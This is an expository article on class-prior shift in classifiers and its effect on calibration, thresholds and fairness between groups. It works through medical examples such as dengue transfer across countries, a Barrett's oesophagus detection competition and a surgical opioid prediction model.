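# Class-prior shift and fairness when classifiers favour common classes

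## Class frequencies, shift and the measures of unequal service

A classifier is a program that uses the features of a case, such as a patient, a photograph or a loan application, to assign it one class from a fixed list. It learns from labelled examples what each class looks like and how common each class is. When the features of a case are ambiguous, the classifier relies on these frequencies and usually chooses the common class. That is sensible as long as the class frequencies in use match those in the training data. When they don't, the classifier too readily predicts the classes that were common in training. The resulting errors harm people whose condition was rare in the training data, and groups in which that condition is frequent.

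Dengue fever gives a concrete case. Lu, Li and Evans (2025), in *Assessing generalizability of a dengue classifier across multiple datasets*, took public data on patients with suspected infections from five Asian countries and fitted the same small model to each dataset: a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, using age, white blood cell count and platelet count. In the Philippine data 16% of the patients had dengue; in the Thai data 61% did. When the researchers applied each model to the other datasets, the probabilities tended to come out too high or too low, particularly where the dengue rates differed. A model fitted to the Philippine patients has learned that five in six have something else, so in the Thai hospital one would expect it to underrate dengue. Correcting the probabilities for the true dengue rate improved the fit in 20 of 28 pairs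 of training and test data. (The other eight matter too, and the reason for them is probably not the dengue rate.)

### From features to a decision

The class prior, which medical papers call prevalence, is the share of cases in a population that belong to a class. In the Philippine data, the prior for dengue is 0.16. The posterior is the probability that a case belongs to a class given its features. This is what a doctor wants to know, such as how probable dengue is given a patient's age and blood counts.

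Many classifiers compute the posterior in two steps. They give each class a raw score, called a logit, and then convert the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The margin is the amount by which the correct class's logit exceeds those of the other classes. Some corrections for skewed class frequencies adjust the logits directly. Logit adjustment, for example, adds an offset computed from the class priors to each logit.

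A decision rule turns a classifier's probabilities into a predicted class. With two classes, the usual rule is to call a case positive if its probability reaches a threshold, such as 0.5. With more classes, the default is to pick the class with the highest score, a rule known as argmax. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, reviewed 53 publications on medical image data and found that about three quarters reported no decision rule, which they take to mean argmax. Thresholds transfer poorly between datasets. Lu and colleagues used 0.21 for the Philippine data and 0.59 or 0.64 for the Thai data, depending on the day of the blood test.

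Recall is the share of a class's true cases that the classifier finds. For the positive class it is also called the true positive rate (TPR) or, in medicine, sensitivity. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of true negatives that the classifier calls positive. Accuracy is the share of all cases it gets right. It combines the two rates in proportion to how common the classes are, which makes it nearly useless for rare classes. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) reports on RARE25, a competition to detect early cancerous change in Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the lining of the gullet. The competition scored entries at a ratio of 100 normal images to each cancerous one. At that ratio, a program that calls every image normal is 99% accurate but misses every cancerous image. Its balanced error, which averages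 the classes' error rates with equal weight, is 50%, the same as random guessing.

Balanced error can also make a classifier look better than it is, as Jaspers and colleagues warn. A detector with a recall of 90% and an FPR of 10% has a balanced error of 10%. Among 10,000 normal images and 100 cancerous ones, it finds 90 cancers and raises 1,000 false alarms, so only about 8% of its alarms are correct. This share is the positive predictive value (PPV), which depends heavily on the class prior.

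Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 30 in 100 of the patients to whom it gives a 30% chance of dengue will have it. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. The usual measure of ranking is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ordering. Halving all the predicted probabilities does not change the AUC.

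### Imbalance is not shift

Class imbalance means that some classes have far more training examples than others. The classes with the most examples are the head classes, those with the fewest the tail classes. All of this describes one dataset. Class-prior shift describes a difference between two populations: the class priors change between training and deployment while each class still looks the same. (Other names for it are label shift, prior probability shift, target shift and, in medicine, prevalence shift.)

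Class imbalance and prior shift can each occur without the other. A clinic that trains a model on its own unfiltered records of a rare disease and uses it on next month's patients has imbalance but little or no shift. Godau and colleagues tested nearly the reverse case. For 30 medical image tasks, they compared a class-balanced test set with simulated deployment sets in which the most common class outnumbered the rarest by up to ten to one. Calibration error generally grew as the difference in class frequencies increased. RARE25 has both problems, since its training set holds 2,937 normal images and 158 cancerous ones, roughly 19 to 1, while the ratio in the evaluation is 100 to 1.

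The confusion does practical harm because a common remedy for imbalance produces shift. Developers often duplicate or discard examples until all classes are equally frequent. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, point out that this re-balancing causes prevalence shift, because the class frequencies among the clinic's patients have not changed.

The importance weight of a class is its deployment prior divided by its training prior, and it measures how much the frequency of that class has shifted. Between the Philippine and the Thai data, the weight is 0.607/0.163, or about 3.7, for dengue and 0.393/0.837, or about 0.47, for everything else.

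Class-prior shift has two relatives that call for different treatment.

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-prior shift | How common each class is | The features of each class | An outbreak doubles the share of fever patients with dengue |
| Covariate shift | How common each kind of case is | The probability of a class given the features | A clinic starts to see older patients, but risk at any given age is as before |
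| Concept shift | The relation between features and class | Often, by definition, the frequencies | Doctors give an old X-ray pattern a new diagnosis |

Covariate shift leaves the posterior unchanged, so a model that has learned it well needs no correction. Class-prior shift changes the posterior, even though nothing about the disease has changed. A fixed decision rule keeps its recall and FPR under a pure class-prior shift, but the model's calibration suffers and the chosen threshold no longer suits the population. The two shifts can also coincide. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) mentions the case in which the features determine the label with certainty. Class frequencies then do no harm, because there are no ambiguous cases for them to affect.

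Concept shift is the hardest kind of shift to repair. Knowing the new class frequencies does not help much if the classes mean something else. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of patchy shadows on chest X-rays, which might have counted as bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and as COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards. Castro and colleagues see little remedy for changed labelling other than relabelling some of the data. Papers define the term differently. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) reserves it for cases where the link between features and class changes in both directions, while Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments*, apply it to a change in any conditional distribution. They add demographic shift, a change in the proportions of the groups in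 the population.

### When does each class still look the same?

Class-prior shift rests on the assumption that a dengue patient in Thailand resembles a dengue patient in the Philippines. The best general argument for this assumption is causal. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf et al., 2012) uses the example of handwritten digits. A person's intention to write a 7 produces the image, so the frequency of 7s can change without changing how a 7 looks. A disease likewise produces its symptoms. Predicting a cause from its effect is called anticausal prediction. The assumption has no such support in causal prediction, where an effect is predicted from its cause.

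Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether editing the image would have changed the label. Their example is a photograph of a skin lesion. If the label comes from a biopsy, editing the photograph would not change it, because the cancer caused the appearance, and the task is anticausal. If the label is a dermatologist's verdict of "benign" or "suspicious" from looking at the lesion, editing could change it, and the task is causal. The same photographs can therefore support the assumption or not, depending on where the labels came from. Even with biopsy labels, the harmless lesions in the dataset are unrepresentative, because doctors only biopsy lesions that already look suspicious.

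Causal direction makes the assumption plausible but does not guarantee it. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, provide a case where it fails badly. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and in 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and models from one site were badly calibrated at the other. If only the class frequencies differed, this would be a class-prior shift with an importance weight of about 28. But most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, used for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The labelling software there also counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist's report raised pneumonia as a possibility. A network trained to tell the hospitals apart correctly identified more than 99.9% of the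 images from each of these two sites. A pneumonia label at Mount Sinai therefore came with sicker patients, different scanners and a looser definition of pneumonia, and the looser definition alone may explain some of the gap in prevalence.

The failure is milder in the dengue data. The Vietnamese and Thai studies enrolled only children, while the Indonesian and Philippine studies enrolled people of nearly all ages. Age, one of the three features, therefore differs among dengue patients across the studies because of who was eligible. Transfer was worst from the Thai children to the Indonesian patients, with an AUC of 0.547, hardly better than guessing. Restricting the test patients to the ages in the training data improved the ranking, which no adjustment for prevalence could have done.

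Mixtures like this are presumably normal. Barrainkua and colleagues think that most real shifts are compound. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited*, studies a family of shifts that consist of a class-prior shift followed by a covariate shift, roughly like a new dengue rate combined with a new age range. How much of the old model one can keep depends on where the change occurs. According to *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026), a model remains usable if only prevalence changes, with some loss of statistical efficiency, but if the way the disease produces a symptom changes, that symptom can no longer be used as evidence.

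### Unfair to a class, unfair to a group

A classifier that misses a rare disease in everybody alike still treats classes unequally, because it diagnoses patients with the common disease but not those with the rare one. Comparing recall across classes reveals this inequality. Rarity alone does not determine recall, though. Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026), in *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, tested a product that applies a threshold of 0.50 to each of seven findings. It found 90% of collapsed lungs (pneumothorax), present in only 2.2% of the examinations, and 64% of cases of atelectasis, a partial loss of lung volume, present in 15.2%. The first figure rests on just 21 cases, but the result is consistent with class frequencies mattering most where the features are ambiguous.

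Service can also be unequal between groups, when a classifier misses the same disease more often in one community than in another. *AI‐Augmented Hematological Signatures for Equitable Detection of Hereditary Hemolytic Anemia Carriers*, a meta-analysis, reports recall of 86.5% in African populations against 92.8% overall. It translates this gap into some 63,000 additional missed carriers per million people screened, at a carrier rate of 10%. That appears to be an error, since a million people would include 100,000 carriers, and 6.3% of those is 6,300. These conditions are common in sub-Saharan Africa, so local rarity cannot explain the gap, and the article calls for more African data in training. Groups can also be defined by age. Flores, Meza and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Classification Models for Identifying Elevated Gastrointestinal Symptom Burden in Honduran Communities*, concluded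 that their model would need separate thresholds by age before clinical use.

A group's base rate is the share of its members who are positive cases. Suppose a screening test covers 1,000 people in each of two districts. In North 100 people are ill, and in South 300 are. The test has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in both districts. Whether the test is fair depends on which measure of fairness is used.

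| Measure | What must be equal in every group | The screening test |
|---|---|---|
| Equalised odds | TPR and FPR | Fair: 80% and 10% in both districts |
| Equal opportunity | TPR only | Fair: the test finds 80% of the ill in both |
| Demographic parity | Share of people with a positive prediction | Unfair: 17% in North, 31% in South |
| Predictive parity | PPV | Unfair: a positive result is right 47% of the time in North, 77% in South |

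All of these measures need to be used with care. Barrainkua and colleagues object that a model can achieve demographic parity by assigning positive predictions at random in the disadvantaged group, and that the measure is contentious where base rates differ. Equalised odds and equal opportunity avoid that objection by comparing predictions with the true labels, but they assume the labels are correct. If doctors in South overlook half the illness there, we can infer little from a recall of 80% on the recorded cases about how well the model detects the unrecorded ones.

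Base rates can also change in one group but not in another. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, imagine a hospital whose model satisfied equalised odds on data from 2019. By 2023, the disease has become much more common in one demographic group and no more common in another. This is an example of group-conditional prior shift, in which base rates change by different amounts in different groups while features given class and group stay the same. Ordinary class-prior shift is the special case with one group, and it assumes that features given class stay the same. That assumption can fail when there are several groups. If a disease looks different in old and young patients and then spreads among the old, the typical patient will look different even though the disease looks the same as before within each age group, so a correction that ignores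 age would rely on a false assumption.

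## How class frequencies set the decision boundary

Two classes and a single population are enough to show how class frequencies shape a classifier's decisions. Bayes' rule gives the posterior for the positive class in three steps: take the class prior, multiply it by the probability of the observed features among positives, and divide by the probability of those features in the whole population. The posterior for the negative class has the same denominator, so dividing one posterior by the other cancels it. Taking logarithms then turns the remaining product into a sum:

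log (P(positive | x) / P(negative | x)) = log (p(x | positive) / p(x | negative)) + log (π / (1 − π))

Here x is the features and π is the prior of the positive class. The left side is the posterior log-odds, which is zero when both classes are equally probable. The first term on the right is the evidence, which measures how much more typical the features are of positives than of negatives. The second term depends only on class frequencies. Under a pure class-prior shift, the evidence for each case does not change, and the second term shifts by the same amount for every case.

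The dengue data give an idea of the size of that move. Take a patient whose age and blood counts are three times as common among dengue patients as among other fever patients. With the Philippine prior of 0.163, the probability of dengue is 37%. With the Thai prior of 0.607 it is 82%. At a threshold of 0.5, the Philippine prior demands features at least 5.1 times as typical of dengue as of anything else, whereas the Thai prior is satisfied with a ratio of 0.65. (This assumes that dengue looks the same in both datasets, which their different age limits make doubtful.)

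With more than two classes, argmax picks the class with the largest sum of log-likelihood and log prior. If a tail class is 100 times rarer than a head class, its log prior is lower by log 100, or about 4.6, so its log-likelihood must be higher by more than that for argmax to prefer it. A trained network's logits combine both terms, so the training prior still affects its predictions wherever it is deployed.

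*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that when the prior changes, an error in the log-odds stays the same size, but the resulting error in the probability may grow or shrink. For example, a model that overstates the log-odds by 0.5 estimates a true probability of 50% as 62%, and a true probability of 1% as only 1.6%.

A constant offset is no longer enough when the classes themselves change appearance. *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (2026) studies detectors of AI-generated images, assuming that real images look the same as before but fakes have changed. Under this assumption, the gap between the old boundary and the best new one varies from image to image.

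### A worked example with two bell curves

Suppose that a blood test yields a single number, x. Among healthy people it follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1). Among ill people it follows N(2,1). The evidence then works out as 2x − 2, which is zero at x = 1, halfway between the two means. Setting the posterior log-odds to zero gives the cut with the highest accuracy:

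x = 1 + ½ log ((1 − π) / π)

If 10% of the training population is ill, the second term is ½ log 9, or 1.10, and the best cut is x = 2.10, which is above the ill group's average of 2. Someone with x = 2 has a 45% probability of illness, so the classifier labels that person healthy. Its recall is 46%, its false positive rate 1.8% and its accuracy 93%. About 38% of ill people fall between 1 and 2.10. Their test results resemble those of ill people more than those of healthy people, but the classifier labels them healthy because illness is rare.

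In a population where half the people are ill, the same classifier's accuracy drops to 72%, while a cut at x = 1 would give 84%. The table shows the counts per 10,000 people, along with two cases at 1% prevalence.

| Share ill | Cut | Ill people found | Ill people missed | False alarms | Accuracy | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.10 (best) | 461 | 539 | 161 | 93% | 74% |
| 10% | 1.00 | 841 | 159 | 1,428 | 84% | 37% |
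| 50% | 2.10 | 2,304 | 2,696 | 90 | 72% | 96% |
| 50% | 1.00 (best) | 4,207 | 793 | 793 | 84% | 84% |
| 1% | 1.00 | 84 | 16 | 1,571 | 84% | 5% |
| 1% | 3.30 (best) | 10 | 90 | 5 | 99% | 67% |

The "best" cutoff here means the most accurate one. Choosing it this way treats a missed illness and a false alarm as equally bad, which is a strong assumption in medicine. If a missed illness does nine times the harm of a false alarm, the extra harm exactly offsets the 10% prior, and the best cutoff returns to x = 1.

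A skewed prior lowers recall for the rare class more when the features separate the classes poorly. If 10% of people are ill and the cutoff is set to maximise accuracy in each case, recall is 93% when the two class means are four standard deviations apart, 46% when they are two apart, and 4.5% when they are one apart.

It is easy to move the cut in the wrong direction. In *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?*, Jhawar and Wang (2026) study methods that update a deployed model from unlabelled data, including a simple one that recentres the cut on the average of the new data. Using two bell curves, they prove that under a pure prior shift recentring always does worse than leaving a balanced classifier alone. In the blood test, suppose a classifier with its cut at 1 is used on a population with 10% ill. The average of x falls from 1 to 0.2, and moving the cut there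 lowers accuracy from 84% to 62%. The cut should instead move up to 2.10. Recentring would be right if the laboratory's instrument had started to read 0.8 too low for everyone in a balanced population, but the average would fall to 0.2 in that case too, so we cannot distinguish the two situations from the average alone.

### Recall stays the same, and more people are missed

Recall is the share of ill people whose test result lies above the cut. Recall and the false positive rate are both defined without the class prior, so a pure prior shift changes neither for a fixed classifier. The blood test detects 46% of the ill whether they make up 1%, 10% or 50% of the population.

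This is easily missed when accuracy falls from 93% to 72%, because the classifier seems to have become worse at recognising illness. In fact an ill person had a 54% chance of being overlooked in the training population and has the same chance now. Training set that chance, by placing the cut where illness was rare. The shift multiplies the number of people exposed to it: the missed cases rise from 539 to 2,696. *Implications of the impact of prevalence on test thresholds and outcomes*, an article on tuberculosis testing, makes the same point about tests in general: prevalence determines the absolute numbers of missed cases and over-treated healthy people, whatever the test's sensitivity and specificity. (Specificity is one minus the false positive rate.)

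The shift also removes the justification for the old cutoff of 2.10. When 10% of people are ill, using 2.10 instead of 1 avoids 1,267 false alarms but misses 380 more ill people. When 50% are ill, it avoids 703 false alarms but misses 1,903 more ill people. If only the total number of errors matters, 2.10 is therefore the better of the two cutoffs at 10% but the worse at 50%.

*Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* shows that a test with higher specificity than sensitivity, such as the blood test with its cut at 2.10, loses accuracy as the disease becomes more common, because accuracy weights the two rates by prevalence. With the cut at x = 1, the two rates are equal, so accuracy is 84% at every prevalence, but the PPV still ranges from 84% to 5%. Negative results also become less reliable as prevalence rises. With the cut at 2.10, a negative result is right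 94% of the time when 10% of people are ill and 65% of the time when half are.

Sources differ somewhat on whether real tests keep the same sensitivity and specificity when prevalence changes. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* advises readers to treat both as stable "for all intents and purposes", while admitting that features of the study or the population can make them vary with prevalence. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* gives more weight to the exceptions, citing a review of 23 meta-analyses in which about one in three showed a statistically significant association between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity. In the pooled analysis, specificity fell by 0.1% to 0.5% for each percentage point increase in prevalence. If that trend held over a range as wide as the 40-point rise in the worked example, specificity would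 fall by 4 to 20 points.

In another example from the same article, the evidence term varies. Among people with systolic blood pressure between 100 and 140, a positive exercise test was 17 times as common in those with coronary artery disease as in those without it. Among people with pressure above 140, it was only 3.8 times as common. At a prior of 10%, a positive result would mean a 65% chance of disease in the first group and 30% in the second. If a new clinic sees both more disease and more high blood pressure, adjusting the prior accounts only for the increase in disease.

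A clinic can check for such complications by comparing recall on labelled local cases with the recall measured in development. If the two differ clearly, something besides the class frequencies has changed.

### A balanced classifier where disease is rare

The opposite mistake is to train on equal numbers of ill and healthy people and then screen a population in which illness is rare. Balanced training puts the cut at x = 1. Among 10,000 people at 1% prevalence, this cut correctly flags 84 of the 100 who are ill but also flags 1,571 who are healthy, so only about one positive result in twenty is correct.

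Moving the cut to the most accurate position, 3.30, removes nearly all the false alarms but also nearly all the detections. The classifier then detects 10 of every 100 ill people, and its accuracy is 99.05%, barely above the 99% it would get by calling everybody healthy. No choice of cut makes this blood test a good screening test at 1% prevalence. The prior determines which trade-off between missed cases and false alarms is best, but only better features or a better model can improve the available trade-offs.

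RARE25, the competition on early cancerous change in Barrett's oesophagus, shows the same limit in systems that specialists built for the task. Eleven teams from seven countries submitted a final system. The hidden test set held 26,408 images, of which 3,232 (12%) showed cancerous change. Jaspers and colleagues ranked the systems by their PPV at the threshold where each found 90% of the cancerous images. To score the systems at a ratio of 100 normal images to 1 cancerous image, they drew 1,000 samples, each with all the normal images and just enough of the cancerous ones.

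The winning system had a PPV of 32% on the full test set, but its median PPV was 3.5% with 100 cancer-free images for every cancer image. All the other systems did worse at that ratio. The winner's fall is close to what Bayes' rule predicts. A PPV of 32% at 90% recall implies a false positive rate of about 27%, which gives a PPV of 3.3% at 100 to 1. False alarms per detected cancer image rose from about two to about 28. The system's AUC of 0.92 showed that it ranked images well but gave little indication that its PPV would fall this far.

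Drawing fewer cancerous images from the same collection produces a pure prior shift by construction, so the experiment measures the burden of false alarms but does not test whether recall would hold up in another hospital. Other results from the competition suggest that it might not. The University of Tokyo team recorded a mean AUC of 0.946 in cross-validation on the training data and 0.771 on a separate development set. Class frequencies do not affect the AUC, so the drop must have another cause, probably differences between hospitals and imaging conditions.

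The winning team had recalibrated its logits for the expected ratio of 100 to 1. With two classes, this adjustment changes the probabilities but not the order of the images, provided it is applied after the models' outputs are combined. In that case, it cannot change the PPV at a fixed recall of 90% or make the detector better at telling the classes apart, but it can help a clinic choose a sensible threshold.

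The default threshold can be far from a clinically useful one. On a held-out fifth of the training data, the University of York team's model had a recall of 66% and an accuracy of 97%, compared with about 95% for calling every image normal. To reach 90% recall, the team had to lower the threshold to 0.0078, which cut PPV from 78% to 9%. The team had oversampled the cancerous images during training, so the training frequencies alone don't explain why the threshold had to be so low.

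Prevalence can change which system scores best. On the full test set, the winning team also had the highest area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises PPV across all levels of recall, at 0.822. At 100 to 1, the Tokyo team had the highest, with a median of 0.532. Jaspers and colleagues suggest that future entrants try anomaly detection, in which a model learns what normal tissue looks like and flags departures from it. Such a model would not need many cancerous images for training, but it would still need a threshold, and its PPV would still depend on prevalence.

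### Old thresholds on thirty medical image tasks

RARE25 concerns one disease. Godau and colleagues studied 30 image tasks, ranging from X-rays to microscopy, which give a better idea of how generally old decision rules fail. For the 24 tasks with two classes, they compared two common rules, argmax and a threshold tuned on a class-balanced test set from development, with the best possible rule for each simulated deployment set. As expected from the bell curves, the tuned thresholds did not carry over to the new class frequencies.

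Recalibrating the models to the deployment frequencies before applying argmax reduced errors by 25% on average, compared with applying argmax to the original outputs. The researchers measured expected cost, which weights each error by how often it occurs and how much harm it does, but they treated all errors as equally harmful. The improvement persisted when they added random errors to the deployment frequencies they supplied.

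Temperature scaling, a popular recalibration method, divides all the logits by one constant. With two classes, this changes how confident the predictions are but doesn't move the decision boundary, and in the experiments it did not repair calibration under prevalence shift. Recalibration worked when it also added a separate offset to each class's logit, as the prior term in Bayes' rule does.

When classes are more imbalanced in deployment than in training, the most accurate correction moves the boundary further towards the rare class, which can reduce total errors while misclassifying more of that class. In the blood test at 10% prevalence, moving the cut from 1 to 2.10 reduces total errors from 1,587 to 700 per 10,000 people but raises the number of ill people missed from 159 to 539. Minimising expected cost instead can prevent this if the clinic assigns a higher cost to missed illness than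 to a false alarm. If the costs are equal, this is the same as minimising the error rate, which gives no extra weight to errors on the rare class.

Godau and colleagues also measured how badly a balanced test set predicts performance in deployment. Accuracy differed between the two by as much as 0.18 before recalibration and 0.41 after it. The gap probably grew because a model adapted to skewed frequencies does well where they apply but badly on a balanced test set. Recomputing the expected cost with the deployment frequencies gave reliable estimates, even when the frequencies used were slightly wrong. The journal version, *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), adds that these frequencies can be estimated accurately from data, without labels from the new environment.

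### An error guarantee that holds only on average

Class frequencies can also undermine a statistical guarantee. In *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?*, Lazem and Teahan (2026) asked when a language model compressed by storing its numbers with 4 bits instead of 16 can replace the original. The models had to accept or reject items of information that another model had extracted from patient records. The compressed model's decision was used if the gap between its logits for "accept" and "reject" was large enough. Otherwise, the original model decided.

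For each of eleven models, the researchers used 1,250 decisions to set the required gap and another 1,250 to test it. They wanted the compressed model's retained decisions to disagree with the original's at most 5% of the time. At their chosen settings, all the compressed models met this target on the test decisions, with at most 3.9% disagreement. But these rates combined acceptances and rejections, and for OpenBioLLM-70B, a medical model, the many reliable acceptances hid unreliable rejections. The model rejected only about 7% of items, and 17.4% of its retained rejections disagreed with the original model.

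Lazem and Teahan then varied the share of rejections from 5% to 50% while keeping the thresholds fixed. As rejections became more common, disagreement for OpenBioLLM-70B rose from 3.1% to 9.5%. Disagreement for Llama-3-70B, which was less reliable on acceptances, fell from a high of 6.6%. The other nine models stayed below 5%, but at every share tested, at least one of the eleven exceeded the 5% target. When the researchers set separate thresholds for acceptances and rejections, no model exceeded the target, and the highest disagreement was 3.9%. Overall disagreement is a weighted average of the rates for acceptances and rejections, so if both rates are below 5%, it stays below 5% whatever the share of rejections.

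For rare decisions, this protection came largely from not using the compressed model. For three of the eleven models, every rejection had to go to the original model. OpenBioLLM-70B had made only 91 rejections in the calibration data, and even if none of them had been wrong, the method could not have certified an error rate below 7.3%. The lowest rate it can certify from n decisions without a single disagreement is 1 − 0.001^(1/n), where 0.001 is the permitted 10% chance of failure divided among two kinds of decision and fifty candidate thresholds. Certifying a 5% error rate takes at least 135 decisions of the same kind. When a class is rare, the average therefore hides its errors, and there are too few examples to prove that those errors are under control.

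The guarantee covers only agreement with the original model, which may itself be wrong about the patient. The two classes in this study are also the compressed model's own decisions, and the stress test changes their proportions while assuming that each kind of decision stays as reliable as before. A shift in the true classes can break that assumption. In the blood test with the threshold at x = 1, 84% of positive results are correct when half the population is ill, but only 5% are correct when 1% is ill, even though recall and the false positive rate stay the same. If unsupported items became more common in the patient records, the mix of cases the model accepts and the mix it rejects would change in the same way, and even the separate thresholds could fail.

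## How errors on rare classes fall on particular groups of people

A classifier that finds common conditions more reliably than rare ones will serve groups with a larger share of rare conditions worse, even if it has no information about anyone's group. Suppose it finds 95% of cases of a common condition and 50% of cases of a rare one, whoever the patient is. In a community where 10% of ill people have the rare condition, it finds 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 50% = 90.5% of ill people. In a community where 40% have the rare condition, it finds only 77%. For every 1,000 ill people, it misses 95 in the first community and 230 in the second.

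The gap of 13.5 points equals the 30-point difference between the communities in the share of rare cases multiplied by the 45-point difference in recall between the two conditions. An auditor who compared the communities one condition at a time would find no gap, because a patient with the rare condition has the same 50% chance of detection in both. On these assumptions, better recall on the rare condition would narrow the gap without requiring records of group membership.

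Real groups can also differ in how the same condition looks, and then a shared classifier may have unequal recall even within one condition.

### When one group has few positives

Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, prove that imbalanced training data can create an equal-opportunity gap, a difference in recall between groups, in two ways. They consider two groups, A and B, and a single classifier that does not take group membership as an input. The first is prevalence imbalance, where B has a lower base rate than A.

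In a variant of the earlier blood test, the illness raises the marker less in group B than in group A. Healthy people still average 0, while ill people average 2 in A and 1.5 in B, with a standard deviation of 1 throughout. The three cuts are those that gave the earlier test its highest accuracy when 50%, 10% and 1% of people were ill.

| Shared cut | Recall in A | Recall in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
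| 1.00 | 84% | 69% | 15 points |
| 2.10 | 46% | 27% | 19 points |
| 3.30 | 10% | 4% | 6 points |

Raising the threshold from 1.00 to 2.10 misses another 38% of ill people in group A and 42% in group B, so the gap in detection widens. Raising it further to 3.30 loses more detected cases in A than in B, because B has few left.

Ma and colleagues prove this in three steps by comparing the actual population with an imaginary reference population in which B has enough extra positives to match A's base rate.

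First, the scarcity of B's positives makes the classifier stricter. The posterior log-odds of a case with features x are higher in the reference population than in the actual one by log(1 + (R − 1)·b(x)), where R is A's odds of being positive divided by B's, and b(x) is B's share of the positives with those features. Suppose groups A and B are the same size and have base rates of 30% and 10%, so that R is 3.86. A patient with a 30% probability of illness in the actual population would have a 62% probability in the reference population if all positives with the same features came from B, 51% if half did, and 30% if none did. The reference classifier therefore labels cases between the two decision boundaries positive, while the actual classifier labels them negative.

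Second, the stricter rule has to lose a larger share of B's positives than of A's. In this example B supplies a quarter of all positives. If it supplies half of those in the strip, and the strip holds 8.9% of all positives, then the strip holds 17.7% of B's positives but only 5.9% of A's. The actual classifier misses all of the positives in the strip, so the share it detects is at least 11.8 percentage points lower for B than for A, unless B's share was higher to begin with.

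Third, the strip must contain enough people to matter. Ma and colleagues assume that just below the boundary, each unit of log-odds holds at least a share c of all positives. Together the steps give the lower bound:

gap ≥ (κ·c / (w_A·w_B)) · log(1 + (R − 1)(w_B + κ))

Here w_A and w_B are the shares of all positives that come from A and B, and κ is the smallest amount by which B's share just below the boundary exceeds w_B. With κ = 0.25 and c = 0.1, the formula gives the 11.8 points in the example.

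Class counts alone cannot confirm the conditions that the bound depends on. If ill people look the same in both groups, B's share of the positives is the same everywhere, so κ is zero and the guaranteed gap vanishes. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) reach the same conclusion with a different argument in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*: if groups differ only in base rate, any model that ignores group membership, good or bad, has the same recall and false positive rate in each group. The screening test in North and South was such a case. The bound also becomes negligible when the classes are so distinct that hardly any positives lie near the boundary. If the reference classifier already finds a larger share of B's positives than of A's, the stricter rule may only reduce that difference.

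Where the conditions hold, more data of the same composition will not help, because the theorem describes the best possible classifier for the pooled population. For a model trained on a finite sample, the guaranteed gap is smaller by a term for calibration and estimation error.

### When one group is small

The second mechanism, group-size imbalance, can make a classifier miss rare-class members of a smaller group even if the groups have equal base rates. Suppose that among people with a certain combination of symptoms, 40% are ill in group A and 70% in group B, and that the combination is equally common in both groups. If A makes up 90% of the population, 43% of all people with these symptoms are ill, and the classifier labels them all healthy, including the 70% in B who are ill. If the groups were the same size, 55% would be ill and the classifier would label them all ill.

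The proof takes the same three steps, but the reference population now gives the groups equal size and leaves everything within each group unchanged. The lower bound is:

gap ≥ (κ·c·s / (w_A·w_B)) · (a − ½)

Here, a is A's share of the population, and s is the slowest rate at which the log-odds just below the boundary rise as B's share grows. If the other quantities stay roughly constant, the guaranteed gap grows in proportion to A's majority.

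The crucial condition is that s is positive, meaning that near the boundary a member of B is more likely to be ill than a member of A with the same features. A low base rate in B tends to reduce s, so if a group is both small and rarely ill, its size guarantees a gap only when its local excess of risk is large enough to compensate. Where B's risk is lower than A's, the pooled classifier overestimates B's risk, and one would expect B to suffer false alarms rather than missed cases. The other conditions still apply, and enlarging B must not lower the log-odds of cases just above the boundary, since the reference classifier would then lose some positives while gaining others.

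In simulations with 15 features and logistic regression, Ma and colleagues varied each imbalance separately. When they reduced the positives in group B from 1,500 to 30 of its 3,000 training cases, the gap rose and then shrank as recall collapsed in both groups, much as in the last row of the table above. When they instead reduced B from 3,000 to 60 of 6,000 training cases, the gap generally rose while overall accuracy stayed comparatively stable, so a developer watching only accuracy would have had little warning.

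### Prolonged opioid use after surgery

Naderalvojoud, Curtin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility*, studied a logistic regression model under a large change in outcome frequency. The model, trained at Stanford, predicts whether a surgical patient will receive a new opioid prescription between 90 and 180 days after the operation. At Stanford 14.7% of patients did, compared with 34.3% in the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), the US health system for military veterans.

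The researchers tested the model on held-out Stanford patients and then on all 397,150 patients in the VHA cohort. They then retrained it on 80% of the VHA patients and tested it on the rest. The AUC fell from 0.74 at Stanford to 0.70 in the VHA and rose to 0.82 after retraining. Performance had been equal across groups at Stanford, but in the VHA the AUC was 0.63 for patients who had received opioids in the year before surgery and 0.68 for those who had not. The differences by ethnicity and by severity of other illnesses were about 0.02.

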